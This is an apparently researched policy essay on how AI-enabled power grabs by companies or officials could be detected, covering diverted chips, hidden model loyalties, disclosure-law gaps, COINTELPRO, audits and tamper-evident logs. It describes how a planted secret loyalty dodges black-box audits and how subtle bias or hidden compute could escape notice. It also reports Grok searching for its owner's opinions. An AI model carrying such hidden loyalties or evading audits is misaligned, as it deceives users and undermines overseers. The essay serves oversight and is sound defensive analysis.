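| AI replaces soldiers or officials | Military and police contracts, staff cuts, rules that let one person command many systems | Contracting officers, budget committees, losing bidders | Saving money or protecting soldiers |
| Hidden loyalty | Unexplained changes to training data or instructions, answers that favour one person | Engineers who review changes, auditors with the training data, sometimes users | A rushed correction or accidental bias |
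| Exclusive access | Access logs with few names, a version without ordinary limits, chips assigned to an unnamed project | Security staff, the team that allocates computing power, perhaps a cloud provider | Protecting an unreleased product |

Each trace has an ordinary explanation, so an investigator would need to see several together. For example, safety researchers often use versions of a model without the usual limits. Such a version would be more worrying if only three executives could use it, nobody had recorded a research purpose, and the company had recently stopped logging what they asked it.

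### When a company is the suspect

The traces of a corporate plot would mostly be in the company's own records. Suppose that a developer owns a million chips and its chief executive diverts 1% of them, or 10,000. If eight chips can run 50 agents at once, the diverted chips could run

10,000 ÷ 8 × 50 = 62,500 agents.

A 1% change in a data centre's electricity use would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. The team that allocates the chips would see a project using 10,000 of them, but might accept a code name and an executive's approval as an explanation.

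Changes to a public model's instructions are easier to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and users noticed almost at once. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions. A more careful change might make a model favour one candidate only when an undecided voter asked about an election. Each user would see one slightly biased answer and have no reason to complain.

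Besides an oversight board, Stix and colleagues want a dedicated team to monitor how staff use internal models. Such a team could notice an executive using an unrestricted model for a private project. But the team would work for the company, and the executive might be able to fire its members. A government would learn of the problem only if someone on the team was willing to report it.

### What disclosure laws leave out

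California's SB 53 does not require developers to assess whether their models could concentrate power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) cites a warning that people who control powerful systems may use them to "suppress dissent" and spread propaganda, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties and enormous property damage.

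Even a very damaging power grab might not qualify. If a chief executive personally directed a model to break into a parliament's computers, the attack would probably not count as an unsupervised cyberattack, because the executive would be supervising the model. It would probably not count as a loss of control either, because the model would be obeying.

California's quarterly filings on internal use have the same gap because they summarise assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's similar filings are unlikely to reveal more.

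The EU's Code of Practice is broader. Developers who sign it must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which could include a campaign to win power by deceiving voters. They must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole. A power grab fits that description, but a developer would have to identify it as a risk and explain how its own leaders might cause it.

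Capability tests would not reveal a planned coup either, because a model scores the same whether or not its owners are planning one. But the scores show how much damage the owners could do with the model, which could help an authority decide whose access records to inspect.

### When the government is the suspect

If officials use AI to seize power, the authority that receives the warnings may be working for them. *Conflict of interest*, an article by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the US bodies able to test models for hidden loyalties are all in the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign government or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. If CAISSI's officials moved to the White House, as reported, it would oversee them even more directly.

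The executive also has considerable power over AI companies. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and other agencies can bring competition cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that officials may not need to threaten a company, because one that wants a contract or faster approval might bias its model towards the government on its own initiative. Investigators would find no improper order in such a case.

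Officials already use AI widely. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, made agreements covering ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. Staff use such models to research policy and draft memos. A model that consistently listed the president's preferred option first could influence many decisions without stating anything false.

SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. An unlawful plot would not qualify for the exclusion, but a developer would have to be the first to judge whether the activity was lawful, probably while the government's lawyers insisted that it was. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

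Classified use is even harder to see. US agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but these leave out national security systems. If an agency runs a model on its own classified network, the developer may be unable to read the prompts, and so unable to do the kind of monitoring that caught some hackers in 2025 and 2026. Developers can still object to contract terms, and the public did learn of Anthropic's dispute with the government over military uses of Claude. But if a company agreed to every term, there might be no dispute to report.

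*The coup that arrived early*, a critique of the Forethought report, argues that events have already overtaken parts of the report's framing and that institutions meant to prevent these dangers may be reproducing them. The second point is a serious problem for government testing, because an office that collects the most capable models without their safeguards for testing would hold the same models that a plotter inside the government would want.

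### Who could watch the government?

Congress has the strongest formal powers. Its committees can demand documents, question officials under oath, examine classified programmes and withhold money. But *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls Congress "structurally incapable" of overseeing the administrative state, partly because legislators have little time. It proposes AI tools that would let staff question long agency records in ordinary language. These tools could help a committee find an odd clause in a contract, but a president's allies in Congress could still choose not to look for one. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can also limit the first briefing to eight members of Congress, who may be unable to share what they hear with their own technical staff.

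Courts are more independent and can compel the government to produce evidence, but they have to wait for someone to bring a case. In February 2013, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. Just over three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed much more about the government's surveillance. A citizen who received subtly biased answers from a government chatbot would face the same problem of proof. Dillingham and colleagues describe a related case in which an appeals court found that the Biden White House had unlawfully pressured social media companies. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

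Inspectors general may be the best placed to detect a plot early. They work inside federal agencies and can examine contracts, logs and often classified material without waiting for a lawsuit. But the president can remove most of them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. An official planning to misuse AI could therefore have a way to remove the people most likely to find out, although a sudden dismissal would itself be a public warning.

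State governments do not answer to the president, and their attorneys general can investigate companies. California's subpoena to OpenAI revealed far more losses of control than the public had known about. But a state has little power to make a federal agency hand over its records, and it normally cannot see classified ones. It would be more likely to find a plot if a company's unclassified records showed an unusual request from the federal government.

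Allied governments might notice a hidden loyalty in a model they had bought, or learn of a plot through their intelligence services. UK AISI already tests American models without some of their safeguards. But an ally that depends on the United States for defence, intelligence and access to frontier models would be reluctant to accuse American leaders. It might warn members of Congress privately, or say nothing until the evidence was overwhelming.

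Reporters can publish without permission from any of these institutions. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) studied government AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and relied heavily on investigative reporting and technical audits. Such work can reveal a great deal, then, even about covert systems, though the study acknowledges gaps. It also found that fragmented systems can support authoritarian practices as centralised ones do, and that their fragmentation lets them escape oversight. A reporter might see one police contract for face recognition and another for predicting crime without learning that officials had combined the two systems to track political opponents.

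### The COINTELPRO precedent

From 1956 to 1971, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme against domestic political groups. It began with the Communist Party and later targeted groups including civil rights organisations, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents and informants infiltrated groups, forged letters and tried to destroy marriages and careers. In 1964, the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide.

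FBI headquarters approved the programme's operations in writing, and field offices reported the results. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976, found that some attorneys general and members of a House subcommittee had heard partial accounts of the programme. None of them stopped it or told the public.

Activists exposed the programme instead when they broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, on 8 March 1971 and stole more than 1,000 documents. They mailed copies to newspapers and to two members of Congress, who gave theirs to the FBI. The attorney general had urged newspapers not to publish, but the *Washington Post* ran a story on 24 March. The FBI formally ended the programme in April.

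Even then, hardly anyone outside the FBI understood what had come out. One stolen sheet contained the word "COINTELPRO" without explaining it. Carl Stern, a television reporter, asked what it meant, sued for the records and received the first of them in December 1973. The programme had taken more than 14 years to come to light, and it took nearly three more for outsiders to learn what its name referred to. The Church Committee's hearings came later.

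If an AI-enabled power grab followed the same course, formal oversight would come far too late. Officials who knew part of what was happening did nothing, which suggests that informing a few people in government is not enough. Courts and Congress did help once outsiders had documents to ask about.

The comparison has several weaknesses. COINTELPRO harassed people over many years but did not seize control of the state, so investigators could still expose it and Congress could still respond. A successful coup might leave nobody with the power to act. Hundreds of people worked on COINTELPRO, whereas an AI version might need very few. There might also be no paper files for burglars to steal, and a government could search its own network for a leaker or delete records much faster than the FBI could in 1971.

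Other differences make detection easier today. Congress created permanent intelligence committees after the Church inquiry and modern inspectors general in 1978. An AI company may hold its own records of what the government asked for, and one employee can copy far more files than burglars can carry. COINTELPRO is also only one case, and people know about it because the burglary succeeded. We can't tell from it how often oversight prevents such abuses, or how many nobody has discovered.

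### Publishing a model's instructions

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to include a rule against helping with coups in their models' instructions and in their contracts with governments. They also want developers to publish the instructions so that outsiders can check whether the rule is there and notice if it is removed.

Grok also showed the limits of this approach. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which users caught searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI's published instructions did not tell it to do this. According to xAI, the model had worked out who built it and looked for its owner's position. Users noticed because Grok displayed its searches.

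Published instructions mostly help detect crude changes to public products. They are little help in detecting behaviour that comes from training, and no help with a separate version for the army or the chief executive. If a version is classified, the developer could show its instructions to a congressional committee and an inspector general, who would at least know which ordinary limits were missing.

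### Looking for hidden loyalties

Auditors need access to a model's training records to look for a hidden loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning a model from outside rarely exposed a planted loyalty, while checking its training data revealed suspicious examples. Questioning has the same problem with other planted objectives. An auditor who can only chat with a government model should not certify that it has no hidden loyalty.

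Dillingham and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent technical team, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The team would test the models used in government, including the commercial ones most offices rely on, for loyalty to particular officials. Independent researchers could audit the commercial versions without waiting for a law. Companies might welcome these audits, since they could tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty that auditors would find it.

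This would remove the clearest conflict of interest, but a congressional majority could still weaken the team to protect a president of the same party. To guard against this, both parties could help appoint the team's leaders, and the team could publish as many of its results as security allows. OpenAI's new outside assessors do not fill this role. Apollo Research, for example, will look for models that work against OpenAI, which would not include a model that served an official with OpenAI's consent.

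### Keeping logs in more than one place

A company or agency that controls the only copy of a log can change it. To guard against this, the organization could send a full copy to an independent body, or use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log. Each night, it would send the fingerprint of that day's log to, say, an inspector general and a congressional office, neither of which could read the log from the fingerprint. If investigators later obtained the log, they could recalculate the fingerprint, and a different result would show that someone had altered the log.

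The log should cover each use of an unrestricted model, each change to its instructions, and any large assignment of chips. Fingerprints can't reveal events that nobody logged, so investigators would also need to compare the log with other evidence, such as how long the chips ran. This arrangement protects secrets better than sending everyone the full logs, but it depends on someone having the authority to demand the originals.

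### Warning several branches at once

A warning is less likely to disappear if several branches of government receive it together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government built AI as capable as people in a single project. It proposes a protected way for technical staff to dissent, a board of experts with authority from Congress to block the training of new models, and contingency plans in case of an internal power grab.

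Her model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a US system created in 1959 to send intelligence to top officials, including the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But in 1979, the most recent year with a detailed public account, only the National Security Agency could send a message on to its final recipients, so a warning about the president would have had to pass through an agency that answers to the president.

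Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities to the board, selected executive officials, an internal audit team and a risk monitoring team. To guard against a power grab, the same reports could also go automatically to congressional leaders of both parties and an inspector general. Adding recipients would increase the risk of leaks, which is a serious problem if a report describes a new way to attack an electrical grid. Warnings about how officials are using a model could therefore go out separately from the technical details.

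Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. Officials and legislators could use contracts and lists of who may give orders to check whether both rules are being followed, without guessing what anyone intends.

Insiders may remain the main source of warning, but SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors and would not clearly cover an employee who reported a plot that posed no risk of mass harm. Giving the government a clearer view into companies could also strengthen an abusive executive. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that later leaders can study the oversight rules they inherit and probe them from inside the state, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cautions that badly executed attempts to prevent a power grab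 could backfire. For instance, a central file of every company's access logs would show a president which engineers had objected to an order.
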